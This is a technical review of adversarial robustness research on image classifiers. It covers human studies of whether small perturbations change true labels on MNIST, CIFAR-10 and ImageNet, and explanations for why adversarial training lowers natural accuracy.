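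The Bayes classifier uses all the features. Each weak feature contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its two normal densities, which simplifies to 2η = 0.6 times its value. The strong feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, with the sign of x₁. The logarithm of the odds in favour of class +1 is therefore

$$2.94\,x_1+0.6\,(x_2+\dots+x_{101}).$$

For a typical input of class +1, the strong feature is 1 and the weak features add up to 30, so the total is 2.94 + 18 = 20.94. Lowering every weak feature by ε reduces the total by 60ε, so the total reaches zero and the Bayes label changes at ε ≈ 0.35. The attack does not change the strong feature, because that feature is always +1 or −1 in the data and the Bayes classifier is undefined for values in between. For the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is misleading, the typical total is only 15.06, and the label changes at ε ≈ 0.25.

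The table gives the percentage of inputs that each classifier labels correctly when the attack shifts only the weak features and the original label still applies.

| ε | Average of weak features | Strong feature | Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87 | 95 | 99.95 |
| 0.1 | 97.72 | 95 | 99.07 |
| 0.2 | 84.13 | 95 | 92.01 |
| 0.3 | 50.00 | 95 | 66.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 95 | 0.58 |

The strong feature begins to outperform the Bayes classifier at a perturbation limit of about 0.175. This happens well before the limit is large enough to change the Bayes label of a typical input, because many inputs lie closer to the boundary.

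At ε = 0.6, no classifier can do well on both measures. The attack shifts the mean of each weak feature from 0.3 to −0.3, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Let u be the share of inputs on which a classifier follows the strong feature when the weak features come from the opposite class. Let v be the share on which it goes against both when they come from the same class. Without an attack, the strong feature conflicts with the weak ones 5% of the time, and with an attack 95% of the time. This gives

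$$\text{natural error}=0.05u+0.95v,\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=0.95u+0.05v.$$

Robust accuracy can therefore be at most 19 times the natural error. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy at this limit. Tsipras and colleagues proved the general bound, with a factor of p/(1 − p) for a strong feature that matches the label with probability p. More training data would not help, because the bound applies to every classifier.

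The theorem uses the carried-over label, so its meaning depends on whether that label is right. A judge who looks only at the strong feature sees no change at ε = 0.6, so by that standard the averaging classifier makes a sensitivity error on nearly every input and the trade-off is real. Under the Bayes standard, the odds are about 3.5 million to one that a typical altered input belongs to the other class. The averaging classifier is then right to change its prediction, and the strong-feature classifier makes an invariance error by keeping its own. Under Suggala and colleagues' definition, with the Bayes classifier as g, this attack wouldn't count as adversarial.

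Neither standard is clearly correct. The judge who looks only at the strong feature disagrees with 5% of the original labels, so that judge can't be the person who supplied them. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use features that people ignore. The Bayes classifier is also limited, because it assumes that inputs come from the unaltered distribution. Suppose that attackers alter a share q of all inputs at ε = 0.6. An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 is then either an altered member of class +1, with a weight of 0.95q, or an unaltered member of class −1, with a weight of 0.05(1 − q). Once q exceeds 5%, the altered case is more likely, so the best guess is +1, the label the input had before it was altered.

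## Whether the usual limits allow true labels to change

The usual limits rest on the assumption that small perturbations don't change an image's true label. Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real images, so only people can test this assumption, and few studies have asked people to label images perturbed within the usual limits. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the assumption fails for at least a fifth of the digits tested. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it fails for a smaller share, which depends on what counts as a changed label. On ImageNet, most of the evidence concerns perturbations larger than the usual limit of 4/255.

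### Turning one digit into another

Ordinary attacks are poor at finding perturbations that change the true label, because they search for changes that affect how a network classifies an image, not how people do. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues therefore altered 100 MNIST test images to look more like other digits. For each test image, their program took training images with a different label and rotated them by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to six pixels, and sheared and resized them. It kept the version closest to the test image as a target, then moved each pixel value of the test image towards the target by at most ε. The program only used target classes that tended to give convincing results, so it always moved a 1 towards a 7 or a 4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

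Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful only if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The labels were unanimous for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of people agreed on the other two, so careless labelling can't explain the results. The table shows how often each method changed the label.

| ε | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
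|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The pixel values help explain the increase between the two limits. MNIST digits are nearly white strokes (1) on a black background (0). At ε = 0.3, an attacker can dim an old stroke to 0.7 and draw a new one at 0.3, which leaves the old stroke more than twice as bright. At 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the two strokes look much more alike. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

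All four percentages are lower bounds, because a failed attempt doesn't prove that no label-changing perturbation exists. At 0.4, the program missed most of the label changes that a person with an editor could find. At 0.3, the person did only slightly better than the program, which suggests that many digits keep their label at that limit, though one person's attempts on 50 digits aren't enough to establish this.

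### How robust models classify the altered digits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues next ran several existing models on the digits that people had relabelled. The table compares each model's robust accuracy, which uses the original labels as usual, with its agreement, which is the share of relabelled digits that the model labels as people did. Binary-ABS is a defence that turns every pixel black or white before classifying the image.

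| Model | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| PGD training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The models with high robust accuracy agree with people least. The samples are small (if the figures at 0.3 cover the program's 21 successes, 33% is seven images), but the pattern is the same at both limits. Binary-ABS shows how such an error happens. It rounds each pixel to black or white, which protects it against faint noise but also erases faint strokes. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a 1 altered so that people read it as a 4. The strokes that turn the 1 into a 4 are grey, with values below 0.5, so rounding erases them and the classifier receives the same image for both digits.

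The most striking results came from a certified model, which comes with a proof for each certified image that no alteration within ε changes the prediction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind TRADES) trained this MNIST model in 2019, with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On 100 digits altered by a program at that limit, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave the altered digits only 63% of the time. (The introduction of *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* gives the second figure as 60%.) On the 50 digits altered by hand, the model agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

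The proof correctly guarantees that the model's prediction stays the same, but at this limit the prediction often should change. These results follow almost directly from that guarantee. People changed their label on 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that never changed its prediction would agree with them on about 63% and 12%, respectively.

The usual measure of robust accuracy counts every change of prediction as an error, so these figures also cap the score of a classifier that agrees with people. If the handmade digits are typical, a classifier that matched people on every image could score at most 74% at ε = 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. A model that scores 92% at 0.3 must then make an invariance error near at least 18% of the digits, because the 92% on which its prediction holds and the 26% that people relabel must overlap by at least that much. Above the cap,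 a higher score means that the model keeps the old label on more of the digits that people relabel.

### Larger training limits and invariance errors

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues trained MNIST networks with forty-step PGD at limits from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on the label-changed digits. The networks agreed with people less often as the training limit grew.

A network can become more prone to invariance errors even at perturbation sizes it isn't robust to. A network trained at ε = 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, yet it made more invariance errors than an ordinary network on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Even networks robust to changes below 0.1 did worse than ordinary ones. So choosing a limit too small to change any label doesn't entirely solve the problem. The network still learns to ignore faint differences in brightness, and it then tends to ignore larger changes that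 people do notice.

Every model in the table above was 99% accurate on unaltered digits, so natural accuracy did not reveal the problem. This is possible because MNIST images are centred, straightened and almost black and white, so the test set contains hardly any digits with faint strokes. MNIST also contains shortcuts, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in this dataset and hardly changes under an attack at 0.4, but would be a poor guide to handwriting in general.

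### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

As a share of the pixel range, the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is about a tenth of the MNIST limit, and researchers generally thought it too small to change an image's true label. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) writes that the benchmarks rest on the assumption that changes of 8/255 never alter the class people see. Earlier evidence of label changes came from larger limits. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter reported in 2018 that changes of 25/255 could reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and Addepalli and colleagues used a limit of 16/255 when they turned a frog partly into a deer.

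Bartoldson and colleagues tested the assumption at 8/255. They ran AutoAttack on their best model, which has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and kept the 2,629 altered test images that the model misclassified. Three people chose one of the ten classes for each altered image and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also classified the altered versions.

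An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The confidence rule was meant to keep lucky guesses from making an image valid. By this test, 1,902 images were valid and 727, or 7.3% of the whole test set, were invalid.

Only some of the invalid images had changed class. In 39% of them, or about 280, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model, and the picture often showed clear features of the new class. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive and the rest, in which no object was clearly visible, ambiguous. The MNIST study's definition puts ambiguous images in the garbage class and doesn't count them as label changes. The share of test images that AutoAttack clearly moved into another class is therefore closer to 3% than 7%.

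Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy is 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%. The change matters on a leaderboard where the best models differ by a point or less. However, about 72% of the images that fooled the model were still valid, so label changes explain only a minority of its errors under attack.

The study also estimated how well people would do on all 10,000 attacked images. On the 2,629 that fooled the model, the three people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they recognized all of the other 7,371, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. But the attack can't explain all of the missing 9.54 points. They were only about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so they mislabelled more than a tenth of those too, as the images are small and sometimes hard to make out. Nearly a third of their errors might have happened without any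 attack.

The study's main weakness is its small size. It used only three people, all from the research team, and a language model could help decide whether an image was valid. The deceptive images are better evidence than the total because most of the people had to make the same mistake on each one, but a larger group of outside judges might still give a noticeably different count.

The 7.3% figure also depends on the model, because AutoAttack followed the gradients of one exceptionally robust network. Such gradients tend to produce changes that people find meaningful, while the changes from attacks on ordinary networks look like faint noise. The same attack on an ordinary network would probably produce far fewer invalid images. Still, a deceptive image lies within 8/255 of a test image whichever network was used to find it. AutoAttack also stopped once it had fooled the network. A search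 aimed at changing how people label an image, like the one on MNIST, might succeed on many more CIFAR-10 images.

Attacks used in training can also change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues give one example, a horse that the ten-step PGD attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Training would still label it a horse. They didn't count how often this happens, so the share of wrong labels in ordinary CIFAR-10 training is unknown.

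Fort offers some informal support from CIFAR-100. He showed a lecture audience two images attacked at 8/255 and a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the attacked model had. Two selected images can't show how common such changes are, and a short list makes it easier to settle on the attacker's class. But Fort used a different model and dataset from Bartoldson and colleagues, so the effect doesn't seem limited to their network.

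The size of a change is only a rough guide to whether it alters the true label. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) shows a CIFAR-10 image of a horse that is still easy to recognize after an attack with an L2 size of 1.2, more than twice the usual limit, and concludes that the direction of a change matters as much as its size.

### Distances between classes

The strongest apparent evidence that the usual limits are safe comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020). *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. It covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes, here with images 64 pixels on a side). The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, leaving out a few duplicated or very noisy images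 in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

| Dataset | ε in their experiments | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Every distance is more than twice the ε beside it, and the distances from test images to training images of other classes are even larger. The usual MNIST limit of 0.3 is also less than half the MNIST distance, but 0.4 is not.

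From this Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on such data. Their classifier gives an image the label of the nearest class, where the distance to a class means the distance to its closest member. Let s be the smallest distance between two classes, and suppose an attacker moves an image x of class y to x′, at most ε away. Then

$$\text{distance from }x'\text{ to class }y\le\varepsilon,\qquad \text{distance from }x'\text{ to any other class}\ge s-\varepsilon.$$

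If images from different classes are at least s apart, an image altered by at most ε stays within ε of its own class and at least s − ε from any other. Its own class is therefore closer whenever ε < s/2, and a classifier that picks the nearest class still outputs the original label y. On CIFAR-10, an altered image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

The theorem uses the original label throughout, so "robust" here means giving that label everywhere within ε, whether or not people would still agree with it. An MNIST digit that people now read as a 5 may still be closest to the 3 it came from, and the classifier would call it a 3. This is correct under the theorem's definition but an invariance error by the human standard. The two MNIST results are therefore consistent, even though the theorem covers a limit of 0.3 and people changed their label on at least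 21% of the digits at that limit.

The distances can't rule out label changes either, though they can show that a limit is too large. As with the limits that Chowdhury and Urner estimate from training images, the nearest image of another class may be missing from the dataset, so an attacker may be able to change the label with a perturbation much smaller than the measured distance. Some labels must change before the full distance. The two closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so an equal blend of the two is 0.106 (27/255) from each. The blend can't clearly belong to both classes, so at least one of the original images loses its label within that distance.

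The large distances on MNIST mostly reflect how the L-infinity norm works. L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any one pixel, and nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. Two digits with different shapes will almost always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, and that pixel alone puts them far apart. But people can see a stroke that isn't fully white, and one at 0.3 or 0.4 of full brightness can be enough to change the digit they read.

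Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem concerns every image each class can produce, while they measured only existing datasets. A larger collection may contain images of different classes that are closer together. They argue that such pairs must be rare, since hardly any turned up in the data, so high accuracy and robustness on these test sets should still be possible. This is reasonable, provided that robustness means keeping the original label.

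### The predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues connected invalid images to a limit on what further training can achieve. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For artificial images as good as real ones, it is approximately

$$\text{loss}=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48,$$

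where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves a loss of 0.48. A straight line fitted to their results converts loss to accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\times 0.48\approx 0.898.$$

Robust accuracy at 8/255 should therefore level off near 90%, no matter how large the network and dataset become. Getting close to that limit would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model. The 90% figure is uncertain, because another formula they fitted to the same kind of data leaves a loss of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into an accuracy of about 87%.

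The prediction is very close to the 90.46% estimated for people, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as a sign that invalid images cause the ceiling. That would make sense for a network that classifies images roughly as people do, because the same images would change its answers. But invalid images don't have to limit accuracy measured against the original labels. The certified MNIST model kept 87% robust accuracy at a limit where people changed their label on 88% of the handmade digits.

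A result on CIFAR-10 itself supports the same conclusion. To check that a standard network could represent a robust and accurate classifier, Yang and colleagues trained one with access to the test images. It reached 100.00% natural accuracy and 99.99% accuracy at ε = 0.031 under ten-step PGD, their standard attack, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack. Because the network was trained with access to the test images, the result does not measure performance on new images. It still suggests that the original labels of the test set can be kept almost everywhere within 8/255, including around images that an attack can make deceptive.

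The 90% figure is best read as a forecast for networks of this design trained in this way. Its match with human accuracy may be partly a coincidence, since the human estimate includes ordinary mistakes on unaltered images and comes from attacks on a single model. A future network could also score well above 90% by learning to keep labels that people would change, as the MNIST models did, in which case its higher robust accuracy would not mean that it was better at recognizing what the altered images show.

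### Larger photographs

For ImageNet, the clearest human evidence is in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023). They perturbed photographs from nine animal classes, using either an ordinary network or adversarially trained ones to compute the perturbations. Online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine classes. Perturbations with an L2 length of 30, computed with a network trained at an L2 limit of 3, changed about 90% of participants' answers. When the attack targeted a particular class, participants chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations from the ordinary network had very little effect.

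This supports the suspicion that the count of invalid CIFAR-10 images depended heavily on the robustness of the attacked network. It doesn't show that labels change at the usual ImageNet limit. Each image has 150,528 values, so changing every one by 4/255 gives an L2 length of only about 6.1, a fifth of the length Gaziv and colleagues used. It also took a perturbation about twice as large to cause as many errors in people as in a robust network. So there must be a range of sizes in which the network often fails, people mostly don't, and the original label is still a fair standard.

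Co and colleagues, cited by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, give an example closer to the usual limit. An L-infinity change of 16/255, four times that limit, can make a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and both cats and shower curtains are ImageNet classes. Small objects probably also allow label changes, since an attacker can cover one without changing much of the picture.

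More recent human studies test different things. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed people photographs of birds, some of them attacked at limits from 1/255 to 8/255, and asked whether each had been altered. People can notice an alteration and still name the subject correctly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns, which are far more visible than a change of 4/255, and were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. A limit based on whether people can see a change would therefore be much stricter than one based on whether the true label stays the same.

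Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks place the boundaries between classes where people do. They took four ImageNet networks adversarially trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the networks classified confidently but differently. Sixty people then chose between those two answers. Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to have it disagree with another network, while the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer about 86% of the time.

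The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because the two networks being compared always disagreed and each human answer matched exactly one of them. The result near 50% therefore shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Agreement with 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, is a better measure. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

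The study used new pictures rather than slightly altered photographs, so it does not establish how often an attack at 4/255 changes what people see. It does give a reason to be cautious about using a robust network instead of human judges to decide when an attack has done so.

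## Why accuracy can fall when no label changes

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers natural accuracy by more than label changes can easily explain. AutoAttack at 8/255 clearly changed the true class of only about 3% of the test images, but robust models score on average 7.59 points lower on unaltered images than ordinary networks of similar design. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 lost two points of natural accuracy even when they trained it at 1/255, a limit of one brightness level, which is very unlikely to change an image's class.

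On MNIST, by contrast, at least a fifth of the digits have a label-changing perturbation within a limit of 0.3, yet adversarial training at that limit hardly affects natural accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, even found that adversarial training made an MNIST network slightly more accurate on unaltered digits. Label changes are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a fall in natural accuracy.

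This seems to conflict with the theorem of Suggala and colleagues, in which robustness does not reduce natural accuracy once the definition of risk excludes label changes. But their proof assumes that training can measure errors over the whole data distribution and choose any function, and that a Bayes classifier decides the true label. Real training uses a limited number of images and a network of limited size. If people decide the true label, an attack may also reverse patterns that help to predict the class but that people ignore. Each of these differences could lower natural accuracy, and each should leave different evidence. In the table, the gap is the natural accuracy of an ordinary network minus that of an adversarially trained one.

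| Cause of the gap | Accuracy on attacked training images | Effect of more images | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few images | Can reach 100% | Gap closes | Little by itself |
| Too small a network | Stays below 100% | Little by itself | Gap closes |
| Discarded patterns | Can reach 100% | Gap levels off above zero | Gap levels off above zero |

### Too few training images

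Raghunathan and colleagues built a problem in which every label is correct and an accurate, robust solution exists, yet adversarial training still raises natural error. The task is to predict a number y from a number x. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the rest lie a small distance ε to either side of one. The true y is x rounded to the nearest whole number, so its graph is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number, and moving a whole number by ε never changes y.

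The program fits a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes close to the training points while bending as little as possible. In ordinary training, this curve is a straight line, which also gives the right value at whole numbers missing from the training set. Adversarial training requires the same value on both sides of each training point, so the curve must flatten there. Beyond the last training point, for example, the straight line correctly keeps rising, while the flattened curve tends to stay roughly level.

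With 40 training examples, the adversarially trained curve did much worse than the line on new inputs. With 25,000, which included every whole number, the curve came close to the true staircase and had lower error than the line. The training problem is convex, so failed optimization can't explain the poor result with 40 examples. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the true function flat, adversarial training lowered natural error at every sample size. It does harm in the staircase case only because the robust function is more complicated than the line and needs more data to learn.

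The same group's *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) traces the mechanism in linear regression. Its smallest example has three features and adds a second training point. With slightly different numbers, the added point is a small alteration of the original. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, so the third feature is irrelevant, and training starts with one example, (1, 0, 0) with y = 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the program picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, (1, 0, 0).

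Now add the altered copy (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Its true value is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the original label is still correct. To fit both points, the weights must satisfy w₁ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 1, and the smallest such weights are (1, ½, ½). The weight on the second feature has moved halfway to its true value of 1, but the irrelevant third feature has gained a weight of ½. If the features vary independently around zero, with variances v₂ and v₃ for the last two, the mean squared error on new inputs changes as follows:

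$$v_2\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{v_2+v_3}{4}.$$

With v₂ = 1 and v₃ = 9, the error rises from 1 to 2.5. With both variances equal to 1, it falls to 0.5. The correct extra label increases the error whenever v₃ is more than three times v₂, because the program spreads weight evenly over features that don't matter equally. One more labelled example would normally determine all three weights and remove the error.

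Unlabelled inputs can help too, because they show how much each feature varies. Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses it to label the unlabelled data, and then trains a new model adversarially on both. In the three-feature example, this means choosing, from the weights that fit both points, those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs stay closest to the ordinary model's. The result is (1, 0.9, 0.1), with an error of only 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher natural error than the ordinary model, and its robust error is no higher than its natural error.

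They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection. The robust accuracies in the table were measured under a twenty-step attack at 8/255.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| PGD | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
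| Robust self-training, PGD | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The extra images raised both natural and robust accuracy, so they did more than shift the balance between the two. They also helped the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between networks trained with the same images. In that comparison, the gap shrank from 7.9 to 4.6 points for PGD training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. Some of the improvement for PGD may have another source, since the figures without unlabelled images match those Mądry and colleagues published for their own network in 2017.

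Two other results fit this explanation. The network trained with PGD classified 100% of its attacked training images correctly, so its errors on unaltered test images came from poor generalization. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, the gap shrank as the subsets grew. They extrapolated that enough data would close it, but CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were too few to check this.

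A more recent experiment also suggests that adversarial training makes decision boundaries needlessly complicated. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) selected the CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but got wrong under an attack of only 0.8/255. Reducing the training perturbations on these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255 or zero left robust accuracy almost unchanged but affected natural accuracy, which was highest with suitably small perturbations. The same reduction on all the other images badly damaged robustness. Wang and colleagues think that full perturbations near the boundary add detail to it that doesn't carry over to new images, like the steps in the staircase problem. They didn't vary the amount of data, so the experiment can't show whether more images would solve the problem.

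More data doesn't always help, however. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies a simple problem with normally distributed classes. When the model was trained against a weak adversary, more data improved its performance on unaltered inputs. With a medium adversary, more data reduced that performance over some range of dataset sizes, and with a strong one it did so almost from the start. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the strong adversary can change the true label, in which case the model only learns the wrong rule more precisely from extra data. A shortage of data can therefore explain the gap only at perturbation limits that leave nearly all labels unchanged.

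### Too small a network

Kim and Wang argue that label changes can't explain the loss of natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and suggest that the networks may be too small. Their Three Clusters example shows how this could happen. The inputs are points in a plane. One class has two clusters, centred on (1, 7) and (1, −7), and the other has one, centred on (−1, 0). Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction, and an attacker may move any point by up to 1.6 in L2 distance.

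The centres of opposite classes are √(2² + 7²) ≈ 7.28 apart, so a boundary that bends around the single cluster can stay about 3.64 from every centre. An attack of size 1.6 still leaves a typical point 2.04, or ten standard deviations, from this boundary. The Bayes classifier has a boundary of this kind, and the attack can push fewer than 0.1% of points across it.

No straight line can classify all three centres correctly and be at least 1.6 from each. Such a line would have (1, 7) and (1, −7) on one side and (−1, 0) on the other. The point (1, 0) is halfway between the first two, so it would be on their side and also at least 1.6 from the line. Then (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would be at least 3.2 apart, but they are only 2 apart.

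A linear classifier therefore has to trade natural accuracy against robustness. The vertical line x₁ = 0 is five standard deviations from each centre, so it makes almost no natural errors, but an attacker can push about 99.9% of points across it. A sloping line between the top cluster and the other two is far enough from all three centres to resist the attack, but it puts the whole bottom cluster in the wrong class. Kim and Wang placed 55% of the first class in the top cluster and 45% in the bottom one, so the sloping line misclassifies 22.5% of all points, with or without an attack.

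When Kim and Wang ran plain adversarial training on these data, starting from an ordinary linear classifier, the boundary kept switching between two positions over 300 iterations. This is probably because cross-entropy has no upper limit. The points left vulnerable by one boundary produce very large losses, and reducing those losses moves the boundary to a position that exposes other points. Forbidding label changes would make almost no difference here, because hardly any of the attacks change the Bayes label.

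Very small image networks have a similar problem. Kim and Wang describe an MNIST network with four filters in one layer and eight in the next. It reaches more than 99% accuracy with ordinary training, but with plain adversarial training at a perturbation limit of 0.3, it gives every image the same label.

The evidence that size limits the larger CIFAR-10 networks is much weaker. A network that is too small should fail on some of its attacked training images, but the PGD network of Mądry and colleagues got all of them right. Yang and colleagues trained their network on the test images too, and it did almost as well on attacked versions of those. These results show that the networks can fit the data they have, so size alone can't account for the gap. They don't prove that a network of this size could be accurate and robust on every possible image, since a network can memorize a finite set.

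### Predictive patterns that an attack can reverse

Adversarial training might also lower natural accuracy by teaching a network to ignore useful information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. In a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature scaled to have mean zero is useful but non-robust if

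$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S} y f(x+\delta)\Big]<0.$$

A non-robust feature tends to point to the right class on unaltered images but to the wrong one under attack. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model behave this way once the perturbation limit is large enough. Ordinary training uses any feature that helps predict the label, but adversarial training penalizes reliance on non-robust features because the attack reverses them while the label stays the same.

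Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled it as that class. To a person, the images look unaltered and the labels look random. A new network trained only on this set still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

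In a stricter version, a fixed rule determined each new label from the old one. For example, every dog might be labeled a cat. Anything a network learned from the visible object would then lead to wrong answers on the test set. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the small alterations must carry information about the classes that also applies to new images.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They built training sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them with methods other than supervised training, such as learning to fill in hidden parts of an image. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, relative to the same method trained on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score for any method was 0.791 with robust features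 and 0.307 with non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit ordinary supervised training. This is a good reason to doubt that non-robust features describe the objects in the pictures. But a shortcut that works on test images still raises natural accuracy, so a network that stops using it may be less accurate.

Giving up non-robust features need not lower accuracy if the other features in the images are predictive enough. Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which ordinary training relies on non-robust features even though the robust ones would be enough for perfect accuracy. Their relabelling experiment shows that non-robust features are enough for fairly good accuracy, but it can't show that the best possible accuracy requires them.

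*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Networks trained only on the relabelled images reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 59.24% on PathMNIST, the set of colorectal tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%.

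They also used TRADES to train networks that rely mainly on robust features. On unaltered images, these scored about 2 to 12 points lower than ordinary networks. The score fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST, and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans. When the test images were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded, the TRADES networks scored higher than the ordinary ones on every set except the X-rays. On degraded retinal scans, the TRADES network scored 60.90% and the ordinary one 27.72%. The features that adversarial training suppresses therefore help mainly on images made under the same conditions as the training set, so the drop in natural accuracy on a matching test set may overstate what a hospital would lose in practice.

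Mouton and colleagues then repeated the experiments with a limit of 8/255. The adversarially trained networks scored only slightly lower on all five sets than at 4/255, so most of the loss had already occurred at the smaller limit. The networks trained only on non-robust features improved a little on some sets and lost more on others. If doubling the limit had made many more useful features reversible, these networks should have improved more consistently.

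Mouton and colleagues didn't vary the number of training images or the size of the network, so their results don't show why the scores were lower. A TRADES network might have lost 12 points on PathMNIST because it ignored useful features, because it was trained on too few images to learn a more complicated function, or for both reasons.

### What more data and larger networks have changed

On CIFAR-10, the gap in natural accuracy between adversarially trained and ordinary networks has narrowed as researchers have used far more data and much larger networks. In 2017, the network of Mądry and colleagues was about eight points below an ordinary one. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, trained on 500 million samples, most of them artificial, reaches 93.68%, which is 2.3 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel lists for an ordinary network of the same family. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack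 rose by almost thirty points over the same period, so the narrower gap did not come from giving up robustness.

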